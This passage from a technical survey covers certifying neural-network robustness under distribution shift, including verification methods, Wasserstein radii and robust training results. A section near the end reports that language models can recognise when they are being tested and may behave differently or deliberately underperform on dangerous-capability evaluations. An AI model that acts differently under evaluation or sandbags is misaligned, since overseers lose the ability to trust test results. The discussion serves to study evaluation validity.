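The verifier treats the generator and classifier as one network with input $z$. The problem then has the same form as ordinary per-input verification, except that the ball contains generator settings $z$ instead of pixel values.

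Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoid units, whose curved outputs most verifiers can't handle exactly. The layer has one sigmoid for each output value, so it has 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Wu and colleagues handle these units with a refinement loop.

1. The verifier replaces each sigmoid with a region between two straight lines that contains the curve.
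2. It searches this simplified network for a counterexample. If there is none, the original network is safe too, because the simplified one allows everything that the original can do.
3. If it finds a counterexample, it checks whether the values lie on the true sigmoid curves. If they do, the classifier really fails.
4. If they don't, the verifier adds tighter bounds that exclude the false counterexample, and searches again.

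For example, a false counterexample might assign an output of 0.6 to a sigmoid whose input is 0, when the true output is 0.5. The verifier then adds a bound made of two line segments that meet at the true point and stay above the curve everywhere else. It adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round, so most sigmoids keep their simple bounds.

For one pair of MNIST networks, the largest $\delta$ the verifier could certify averaged 0.104 with linear bounds alone, 0.139 with branch-and-bound, and 0.157 with refinement. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify within 20 minutes each.

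| Images | Shift | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The values of $\delta$ are not comparable between rows because each generator has its own scale. The certificates are post hoc because the classifiers had ordinary training, but these classifiers were much smaller than a standard ResNet.

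In a larger test with 500 images per classifier, training on generated shears increased the share of images certified at $\delta=0.1$ from 62.4% to 86.6%. Two other classifiers had nearly equal accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified shares of 37.0% and 73.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the first of these two is significantly less robust, but its lower certified share could also mean that the verifier ran out of time more often.

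Each certificate covers a set of inputs $S(x)$ around one image $x$. By the same argument as for the order-infinity Wasserstein ball, the share of test images that are certified is a lower bound on accuracy under every distribution that replaces each test image $x$ with images from $S(x)$.

The proof's relevance depends on how accurately the generator reproduces real shifts. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, under favourable conditions, a well-trained generator can produce an image close to each real shifted image. But the certificate covers only the generated image, so the classifier could still be wrong on the real one. Training the generator may also require pictures of the same scene before and after the shift, which can be expensive to collect. One advantage is that a failed proof can produce a counterexample people can inspect. If it looks like a realistic foggy photograph,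 the classifier is at fault, but if it is unrecognisable, the generator needs more training.

### Splitting the proof by layer

In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) address the more general question of whether a network meets a requirement for every input distribution in a given set. Their method, the *functional Lagrangian*, splits the proof into one small problem per layer, much as the Wasserstein dual splits its problem into one per test input.

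Let $x_1,\dots,x_K$ be the values at successive layers when the input is $x_0$, and let $c(x_K)$ be the quantity to bound. For any functions $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$,

$$c(x_K)=\lambda_1(x_1)+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1})-\lambda_k(x_k)\big]+\big[c(x_K)-\lambda_K(x_K)\big],$$

because all the added terms cancel. The verifier replaces each bracket with its highest possible value, treating every layer as if it were independent of the others. Only the first term still depends on the input distribution, so the verifier averages that term under the worst distribution in the set.

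Every choice of functions gives a valid upper bound. The best choice gives the exact answer, but finding that choice is as hard as the original problem. Berrada and colleagues therefore use simple functions and tune them by gradient descent. If $\lambda_1$ is linear, the bound depends only on the mean of the input distribution. Adding an exponential term makes it depend on the tails as well.

They tested this on a network that should report low confidence for images outside its classes, even after noise alters them. The network was a convolutional one with 9,972 units, trained on MNIST. The noise had to be independent across pixels, shift each pixel by at most 0.04, and satisfy

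$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\omega}\big]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every } t,\qquad \sigma=0.1,$$

where $\omega$ is the change to one pixel. This condition forces the noise to average zero. It excludes nothing else here, because any zero-mean noise within 0.04 already satisfies it.

The guaranteed AUC is the probability that the network is provably more confident on a random digit than on a random outside image with noise. It was 5.4% when the verifier used only the limit on each pixel, 5.6% with linear functions, and 23.2% with the exponential term. The exponential term probably helps because independent noise largely cancels when a unit adds up many pixels. But guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so even with a guarantee of 23.2%, the detector might be no better than chance. The exponential version took 988 seconds, compared with 228 for the simplest one.

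This certificate covers a set of noise distributions around each image. It would not cover a new scanner that brightens whole images, because that change neither averages zero nor varies independently from pixel to pixel. Berrada and colleagues certified much larger networks, with up to 11.8 million units, but in those tests the network's weights were random and the inputs changed only within a fixed radius. One step in the method also takes time proportional to $3^d$ for $d$ classes, which is manageable for ten classes ($3^{10} = 59{,}049$) but infeasible for ImageNet's thousand.

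### Fairness under shift

A certificate over a Wasserstein ball can also bound unfairness. In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) measure how much a network's output can change when one person is replaced by a similar person, who may differ in gender and in features that correlate with it. They then bound the average of this change for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the test sample.

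Let $V(x,r)$ be an upper bound on how much the output varies among people within distance $r$ of person $x$. Interval bound propagation computes it for about the cost of two runs of the network. If "similar" means within $\delta$, and the adversary moves person $x$ by a distance $t$, then the moved person and everyone similar are within $\delta+t$ of $x$. The unfairness at the new position is therefore at most $V(x,\delta+t)$. The adversary's problem is now only to decide how far to move each person, without choosing a direction:

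$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V(x_i,\delta+t_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\le\rho^p.$$

The certificate is valid only if the computer finds the true maximum. Wicker and colleagues argue that it can, because $V$ only increases with distance. But a sum of increasing functions can have several local maxima under a shared limit on distance, for example when the bounds for two people jump at different distances. Stopping at a lower maximum would produce a false certificate. Replacing the limit with a penalty on distance, as in the Wasserstein dual, would solve this problem, because the computer could then search separately for each person, over only one number.

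The experiments used US census data, networks with two layers of 256 units, and a radius of 0.1. The table compares a network that leaves out gender with one trained to make the fairness bound small. A bound of 1 is vacuous.

| Prediction | Accuracy, gender left out | Fairness bound | Accuracy, trained for the bound | Fairness bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 |
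| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 |
| Health insurance | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

Post hoc verification therefore proved almost nothing about the networks without special training. These networks may still be reasonably fair, because interval bounds get looser as networks get larger and can overstate unfairness. Even for a network with two layers of 16 units, the gap between the upper bound and the worst unfairness an attack found grew to almost a factor of ten as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

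The table below compares the methods described so far.

| Method | Set of distributions covered | Largest network with such a certificate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (Kumar and colleagues) | Order-1 Wasserstein ball | ResNet-110 | Covers only the randomised model |
| Fixed moments (Kishida) | Every distribution with one mean and covariance | 32 hidden units, tested by sampling | Cost grows steeply with the number of units |
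| Learned shift (Wu and colleagues) | Each image replaced by generated versions | Small CIFAR-10 classifiers | Depends on the generator |
| Functional Lagrangian (Berrada and colleagues) | Independent, zero-mean noise around each image | 9,972 units | Guaranteed AUC was below chance |
| Fairness bound (Wicker and colleagues) | Wasserstein ball | Two layers of 256 units | Vacuous without special training |

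### Sampling the robustness of inputs

Another approach is to check how often a network is fragile on a single distribution. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw random inputs and measure the network's confidence on each one and its distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. An input is a counterexample if the network's confidence is high but the distance is short.

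If the thresholds are fixed and at least 1% of inputs are counterexamples, the chance of drawing 459 random inputs without finding one is at most $0.99^{459}$, or about 1%. So if 459 random inputs include no counterexample, fewer than 1% of all inputs are counterexamples, with 99% confidence. If the network is also highly confident on at least 20% of inputs, then fewer than 5% of those confident answers are fragile.

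Blohm and colleagues prove a version that holds for all confidence and distance thresholds at once. Their proof uses a result from learning theory about *ε-nets*, which are samples that contain at least one point from every region of a certain type with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The proof represents each input by only two numbers, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network.

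A complete verifier can measure the distances exactly, but only for small networks. An attack works on large networks, but it may miss the nearest counterexample, and the guarantee then holds only for the distances that the attack finds. The guarantee also covers only whether answers change, so a certified network can still be wrong. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also samples from one distribution, but it runs its computationally intensive robustness test on only some of the inputs and predicts the results for the rest with a linear model, so its result is an estimate.

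The method of Blohm and colleagues extends to a set of distributions if their total variation distance from the sampled distribution is known. A distance of 0.1 can increase the share of counterexamples by at most 10 percentage points. This bound is useful for a small change in the mix of patients, but not for the move from Mount Sinai to the NIH, because the two hospitals' X-ray distributions barely overlap.

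## How can anyone know that the set contains the data the model will meet?

A certificate over an ambiguity set proves that the network's error rate stays below, say, 20% for every distribution in the set, but it can't prove that next year's patients will follow one of those distributions, because that depends on the patients rather than the network.

An X-ray and a radius fully specify a per-input guarantee, so anyone who later receives an altered copy can subtract one image from the other and see whether the guarantee covers it. A distributional guarantee uses a test sample and a radius, but nobody can observe the next hospital's distribution directly to check its distance from the sample. The sample only approximates the distribution at the hospital it came from, and someone has to judge how different the next hospital could be to set the radius.

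### The sample and its source

Even if the data distribution doesn't shift, a Wasserstein ball around the test sample may not contain the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose each input is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference between corresponding numbers. The points within $r$ of a test input have a volume of at most $(2r)^{10}$. With 10,000 test inputs and $r=0.158$, these regions cover at most 10% of the space. At least 90% of the distribution's probability is therefore more than 0.158 away from every test input, so the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution is at least $0.9 \times 0.158$, or 0.142. A ball of radius 8/255, or 0.031, is far too small to contain the distribution.

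In $d$ dimensions, the same argument shows that the distance can't shrink faster than $n^{-1/d}$. At $d=10$, halving the distance takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data, and reducing it to 8/255 would take at least 37 billion test inputs. If real images lie near a surface of lower dimension, the rate depends on that dimension instead, but for photographs it is probably still higher than ten.

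Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave the first finite-sample guarantee for this kind of optimisation by choosing a radius large enough for the ball to contain the source with high probability. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, points out that this radius shrinks slowly, at the rate $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$.

Gao's reply is that the ball doesn't have to contain the source. It is enough that the worst-case risk over the ball is at least as high as the risk under the source. For a fixed loss with Lipschitz constant $K$, Gao's result implies that, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

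$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+K\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}.$$

$\tau$ describes how concentrated the source $P$ is. It must satisfy $W_1(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$ for every distribution $Q$. Such a $\tau$ exists only if extreme inputs are about as rare as under a normal distribution. If no two inputs are more than $D$ apart, $\tau=2D^2$ always works. In the ten-number example $D$ is 1, so 10,000 inputs and 99% confidence give a radius of 0.030, which is less than a quarter of the smallest radius that could contain the source. The radius would still be 0.030 with a thousand numbers per input.

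The Lipschitz term equals the worst-case risk over the ball only if inputs are unbounded and the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate far from the data, which Gao concedes may be restrictive. The order-2 version needs a stronger condition on the source and a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks. If someone chooses the model using the same data, the guarantee must also hold for every model they could have chosen. The radius then typically grows with the square root of the number of adjustable parameters, although Gao avoids this for some linear and kernel models.

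### What a fixed model changes

The population bound of Sinha and colleagues is large because it holds for all possible weights at once. Its error term contains the factor $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of images. For a million weights and 60,000 images, that factor alone is about 4. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the error term out of the plots that compare their certificate with the worst-case loss on test data.

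Post hoc verification can avoid most of this error term because it concerns only one model. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$, and someone fixes the price $\gamma$ in the dual certificate before drawing the test sample. The penalised loss $\varphi_\gamma(z_i)$ then depends only on input $i$ and also lies between 0 and $M$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

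$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(z_i)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This ball is centred on the source $P$, not on the sample. When the loss is an error rate, the last term is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 independent test inputs at 99% confidence. Trying 20 values of the Lagrange multiplier and keeping the best raises it to 1.9 points. Neither figure depends on the number of pixels or weights.

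The same applies to certified accuracy. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were a fresh random sample, the network that verifiers certified on 66.0% of them at radius 2/255 has a worst-case accuracy of at least 64.5% over the order-infinity ball around the source. Weber and colleagues also centre their Hellinger ball on the source. Centring it on a finite sample would be of little use, since any continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from every finite sample.

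For a fixed model, then, the slow convergence of samples in high dimensions isn't a serious obstacle. But these results only cover the difference between a sample and the patient population of the hospital that supplied it. The difference between patients at Mount Sinai and those at the NIH remains, however many X-rays Mount Sinai supplies.

### Where the radius comes from

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) lets users either set the radius as a design target or calculate it from data as an upper confidence limit. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits the fairness of classifiers, notes that real data drift in ways that are hard to characterise. It therefore assumes that the deployment distribution lies within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original one. Its guarantee depends on this assumption, which the audit doesn't test.

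Gao writes that people who train models often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train a model at each of several radii on part of the data and keep the radius whose model does best on the rest. This can produce a good model, but the held-out data come from the same source as the rest, so the chosen radius doesn't show how far a new hospital's data might be from the training data. Cross-validation can't choose a radius for post hoc verification, because the model is already fixed and its loss on held-out data is the same at every radius.

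Data from several sites are more informative. Suppose a hospital has measured the distance from its own distribution to those of 19 other hospitals. If the next hospital is a random draw from the same population of hospitals, the chance that it is farther away than all 19 is one in 20, so a radius equal to the largest measured distance has 95% coverage. Zech and colleagues had only two outside collections, and under the same assumption a third would be farther from Mount Sinai than both with probability one in three. Distances between past years work the same way, but they do not account for a change that has never happened before, such as the purchase of a new type of scanner.

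A radius is easier to judge if it refers to something familiar. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* suggests testing a diagnostic model on an older population, with a Wasserstein limit to keep the altered data plausible. Many doctors could say whether the average patient might be five years older, but few could say whether a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 is realistic. The test-ordering rate that Subbaswamy and colleagues used is similarly familiar.

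*How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) applies the search for the smallest harmful shift, which needs no chosen radius, to algorithms that sort data into groups. It calculates how far the data must move before a group should split or two groups should merge, and guarantees that no smaller shift of the permitted kind does either. In one comparison, the smallest horizontal shift that caused a split was more than three times as large for one example as for another. These distances are useful for ranking models, but a buyer must still judge whether a shift that large is likely.

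### Measuring the distance to new data

Even after the second hospital has supplied some X-rays, the distance is hard to measure. Weber and colleagues concede that estimating Hellinger distance from data is still largely an open problem. Two samples of X-rays have no images in common, so comparing them image by image gives a distance of 1, even if both came from the same hospital. An exception is a shift that changes only the proportions of the diagnoses, because the distance then follows from those proportions. The value of 0.36 for Mount Sinai and the NIH was calculated this way.

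A classifier trained to tell two hospitals apart gives a lower bound on the distance between their data, such as the 0.98 for Mount Sinai and the NIH. But a classifier's failure to separate two hospitals doesn't prove that their data are close.

Kuhn and colleagues note that a computer can find the exact Wasserstein distance between two finite samples by solving a linear program. On average, this distance is at least as large as the true distance between the two sources. It also varies little from sample to sample, because replacing one of $n$ inputs changes it by at most $D/n$. In the ten-number example, with 10,000 inputs from each hospital, the true distance is at most the measured distance plus 0.021, with 99% confidence.

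This method gives a valid radius from data, but the radius is too large to be useful. Two samples from the same hospital would be at least 0.142 apart on average, so the upper limit would usually be about 0.16 or more even if nothing had shifted. By the tenfold rule for yes-or-no verdicts, limiting the loss of accuracy to 10 points would take a certified radius of 1.6, but the distance from black to white is only 1. The slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate, which using a fixed model had avoided, therefore returns when someone tries to measure a shift.

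Unlabelled X-rays also can't show whether the link between images and diagnoses has changed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* assumes that this link hasn't changed, a condition called *covariate shift*. The separate labelling systems in the study by Zech and colleagues could have violated this assumption.

It is much easier to show that new data lie outside a ball. Kuhn and colleagues give a lower bound on the order-2 distance that uses only the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two distributions:

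$$W_2(P,Q)^2\ \ge\ \|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

If the pixels are uncorrelated, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between each pixel's standard deviations under the two distributions. The bound is exact for two normal distributions.

Suppose a new camera raises every colour value in CIFAR-sized photographs by 0.05, where 1 is the full range. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so the mean of the image distribution moves by $0.05\sqrt{3072}$, or 2.8, in Euclidean distance, and the Wasserstein distance is at least that large. At this radius, the input-noise certificate of Kumar and colleagues, with Gaussian pixel noise of 0.25, would not rule out a fall in accuracy of essentially 100 points. The largest change to any single value is almost 13 brightness levels, more than the 8 levels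 allowed by the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the verification competition. Yet most people would hardly notice a 5% change in brightness, so the choice of distance can matter more than the choice of radius.

If the second hospital can also supply labels, the set is unnecessary. With 500 randomly chosen, correctly labelled X-rays, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error rate there to 6.8 points above the measured rate, at 99% confidence. By comparison, the Hellinger certificate for a network with a 5% error rate was 45.5% when only the proportion of pneumonia cases changed. Distributional certificates are most useful before the new site has any data, but their radius is also hardest to justify then.

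### What is a small change to a prompt?

For a language model, the inputs are prompts, and what counts as a small shift is less clear. One could count edited words, but deleting "no" from "the patient has no history of asthma" is a single edit that reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. One could also have a separate network turn each prompt into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists, but the model under test can treat two prompts very differently even when their lists are close.

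The Hellinger certificates of Weber and colleagues and of *C-RAG* don't require a distance between individual prompts. But someone still has to show that the distribution of next month's prompts will be within the chosen radius of this month's, and the Hellinger distance is no easier to estimate for text than for X-rays.

The easiest guarantee to establish covers a prompt distribution specified precisely enough for a computer to sample from. It is the same kind of guarantee as in the one-hospital case, and it works for a model of any size. If about 46,000 independent draws produce no failure, the failure rate under that distribution is below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. Any group that makes up at least 1% of the prompts then has a failure rate below 1%. These figures assume that the grader recognises every failure, and they don't apply to prompts that the distribution can't produce.

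Recorded conversations are a natural choice for such a distribution. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. For agents, which act through software tools, a second language model imitates the tools' responses. OpenAI also monitors its staff's use of its models, but warns that this usage reflects its researchers' workflows and may not represent use elsewhere. Rare failures can require prolonged observation to appear.

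### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model's behaviour in tests is evidence about its behaviour in use. An X-ray classifier cannot distinguish testing from use unless the images differ. But a language model can infer that it is being tested from details in the prompt, such as an implausible company name or a tool response that contradicts an earlier one. If it then behaves differently, a larger test sample only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

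In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The figure alone doesn't show that the model can distinguish tests from real use, because it might flag a possible test just as often in real conversations. If it did so in only 10% of them, to take a hypothetical rate, the two kinds of input would have a Hellinger distance of at least 0.71, by the same reasoning as for the classifier that separated the two hospitals. If the model misbehaved in 1% of tests, a Hellinger ball of that radius would allow it to misbehave in up to 83% of real conversations. If the model distinguished the two kinds of input perfectly, the distance would be 1 and test results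 would give no guarantee about real use.

That is the worst case, and a model that recognises tests may still behave the same way in them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from whether it behaves the same way when it believes it is in one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's testing, comes closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to score how strongly this awareness was connected to the model's actions. It was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the card gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

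A model that suspects a test could behave better or worse than it does in real use, making test results too optimistic or too pessimistic. In one comparison, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even though their estimates of how often each one would misbehave were inaccurate. A certificate requires an accurate rate, or at least a valid upper limit on it.

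Measuring how often models recognise tests is also difficult. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Replaying real conversations brings the test distribution closer to the real one, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI also reports that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Evidence that one model behaves the same way in tests and in use therefore doesn't show that its successor will, even if the test prompts and the real conversations stay the same.

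## Why does most work train for robustness instead?

A developer who can't prove that a fixed model is robust can change the model instead. *Distributionally robust training* looks for weights $\theta$ that make the worst-case risk small:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)].$$

Ordinary training minimises only the average loss on the training sample. Most researchers seem to work on the whole robust training problem, even though post hoc verification involves only the inner "sup" and so looks like the easier half.

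The evidence that most work trains for robustness comes from descriptions in surveys, not a count of papers. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had paid "much less attention" to evaluating models under distribution shift than to developing algorithms to handle it. They count even a plain test on labelled data from a new source as evaluation, so proofs are only part of that smaller body of work. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), describes distributionally robust classifiers ranging from a 2003 method based on means and covariances to decision trees that resist shifts. Nearly all are ways to choose a classifier, though the survey notes that the method of Sinha and colleagues also produces certificates.

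Bai and colleagues noticed that people trained against Wasserstein balls and then tested with per-input attacks. They instead built attacks and estimates for fixed networks, and proposed two training methods without testing either. The claim that most work trains for robustness is also much weaker for single inputs, where thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 competition.

### What a trainer can change

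The earlier logistic regression had an average loss of 0.30 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, so its worst-case loss over an order-1 ball of radius 0.05 was 0.40. A verifier can't lower that figure, but training could. If training found weights with an average loss of 0.33 and a constant of 1, the worst-case loss would fall to 0.38, although the model would do slightly worse on the original data.

Training can likewise reduce the loss's curvature, which allows a smaller penalty $\gamma$ in the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, and its variance, which tightens the Hellinger bound.

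Failing to find the worst input also matters less in training than in verification. A verifier that misses the worst input near a test image can issue a false certificate, so verification requires a proof. Training can use an ordinary attack, because a miss only means that one update uses a weaker example than it could have. For smooth losses and a large enough penalty on moving inputs, Sinha and colleagues prove that stopping each search slightly short of the maximum has only a limited effect on the final result, however long training runs.

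One disadvantage of training for robustness is that the trainer has to choose a radius or penalty in advance, while a verifier can compute certificates for a fixed model at many radii. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) explains that a small radius may leave out the distribution the model is later used on, while a large one makes the model more conservative.

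### Perturbing each training example

The training method of Sinha and colleagues repeats three steps.

1. Draw a training example $z_0$.
2. Starting from $z_0$, use gradient ascent to find a point $\hat z$ that makes $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$ as large as possible.
3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss at $\hat z$.

The third step is an ordinary training update on an altered example. The trainer can treat $\hat z$ as fixed while computing how the weights should change, because $\hat z$ is at a peak of the penalised loss, where moving it slightly makes almost no difference to that loss. Most of the extra computation comes from the second step, for which Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual, about the same as other methods that train on attacked examples.

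They compared five ways of training a small convolutional network on MNIST digits. All five networks classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Under per-input attacks, the four networks trained on altered digits made fewer errors than the one trained normally. The network trained with their own method, whose penalised loss had a single peak for 98% of the training images, made the fewest errors.

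The training also flattened the loss, which reduces how far an adversary moves an input under a given penalty on distance. Sinha and colleagues measured this distance on test digits for all five networks. The averages differed by orders of magnitude, and their own network had the smallest. But when they halved the penalty and allowed bigger changes, their network did worse than the alternatives, especially when the attack limited only the largest change to any pixel.

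A second experiment tested changes that training had not included. A program learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. In the robust version, each simulated step ended in a slightly worse state than the physics would have produced. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and measured how many steps the pole stayed up, up to 400.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
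|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust program did far better in the harder environments and no worse in the original one. But these are test results from one simple simulation, and no certificate covers them. Sinha and colleagues note that the radius of the Wasserstein ball in this task changes with the program's behaviour, so there isn't a single radius to certify.

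### Training on the worst group

Training takes much less computation when the shift only changes the proportions of known groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the standard method, group distributionally robust optimisation. It gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. When the trainer draws an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again and updates the network with a step proportional to that group's weight.

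Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After one example from each, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. The network then learns more from the group on which it does worse, until its loss on the other group is as high. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than usual, because training requires no search for bad inputs.

Sagawa and colleagues tried this on three datasets with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

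| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training, average | Group-robust, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group-robust, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
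| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the method made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Large networks can memorise their training examples, and these networks classified at least 99% of every training group correctly. The loss was therefore close to zero even for the worst group, so the method had nothing left to correct. The networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement at these settings, although their table lists a 17-point gain for Waterbirds.

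The remedy was *regularisation*, which here means stopping a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or added a penalty on large weights, up to 10,000 times the usual strength. The network could no longer memorise every example, so higher accuracy on some groups meant lower accuracy on others. With ordinary training, the rare group fared worst, and the network classified only 35.7% of that group's Waterbirds training examples correctly. Group-robust training raised the worst group's training accuracy to 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new photographs.

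Some of the benefit is possible without robust optimisation. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks by sampling from every group equally often. After tuning, these networks reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for the group-robust method. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

The results in the standard setting show the risk of relying on the training objective alone. The CelebA network had almost no loss on any training group but misclassified most new images from its worst group. Measuring test accuracy separately for each group was enough to reveal this.

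### Training for the verifier

A network can resist attacks well and still be nearly impossible to verify. *Adversarial training*, the usual defence against per-input attacks, trains on the worst altered image that an attack finds, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified training* instead minimises an upper bound, usually computed with interval bound propagation. This makes the network easier to verify but tends to reduce its accuracy on unaltered images.

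Melis and colleagues combine the two. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a "student" with the same architecture to give each attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The student's training loss also includes the interval bound, with a weight that sets how much provability counts. The table compares teachers and students on small photographs. Each network's true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns.

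| Network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10 student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10 student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet teacher | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet student | 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

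At radius 8/255, the student's true worst-case accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The teacher may well be more robust, since the attack did less damage to it, but nobody can prove it.

The "about 0%" is a rough figure. Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each teacher, with 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none. If those ten were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, but the students still did far better.

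The best training loss is not a valid bound. Training on the interval bound alone gave a certified accuracy of 55.99% at radius 2/255, nine points lower than training on the blended loss. Training on tighter linear bounds usually works worse than training on intervals, perhaps because tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise. The certificates are sound even when the training loss isn't a valid bound, because Melis and colleagues run α,β-CROWN on the finished network, so the loss only has to produce weights that this verifier can handle.

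But the benefit disappears if the interval bound has too little weight. In tests on TinyImageNet, reducing its weight raised ordinary accuracy and, at first, certified accuracy too. Below a certain weight, certified accuracy fell sharply.

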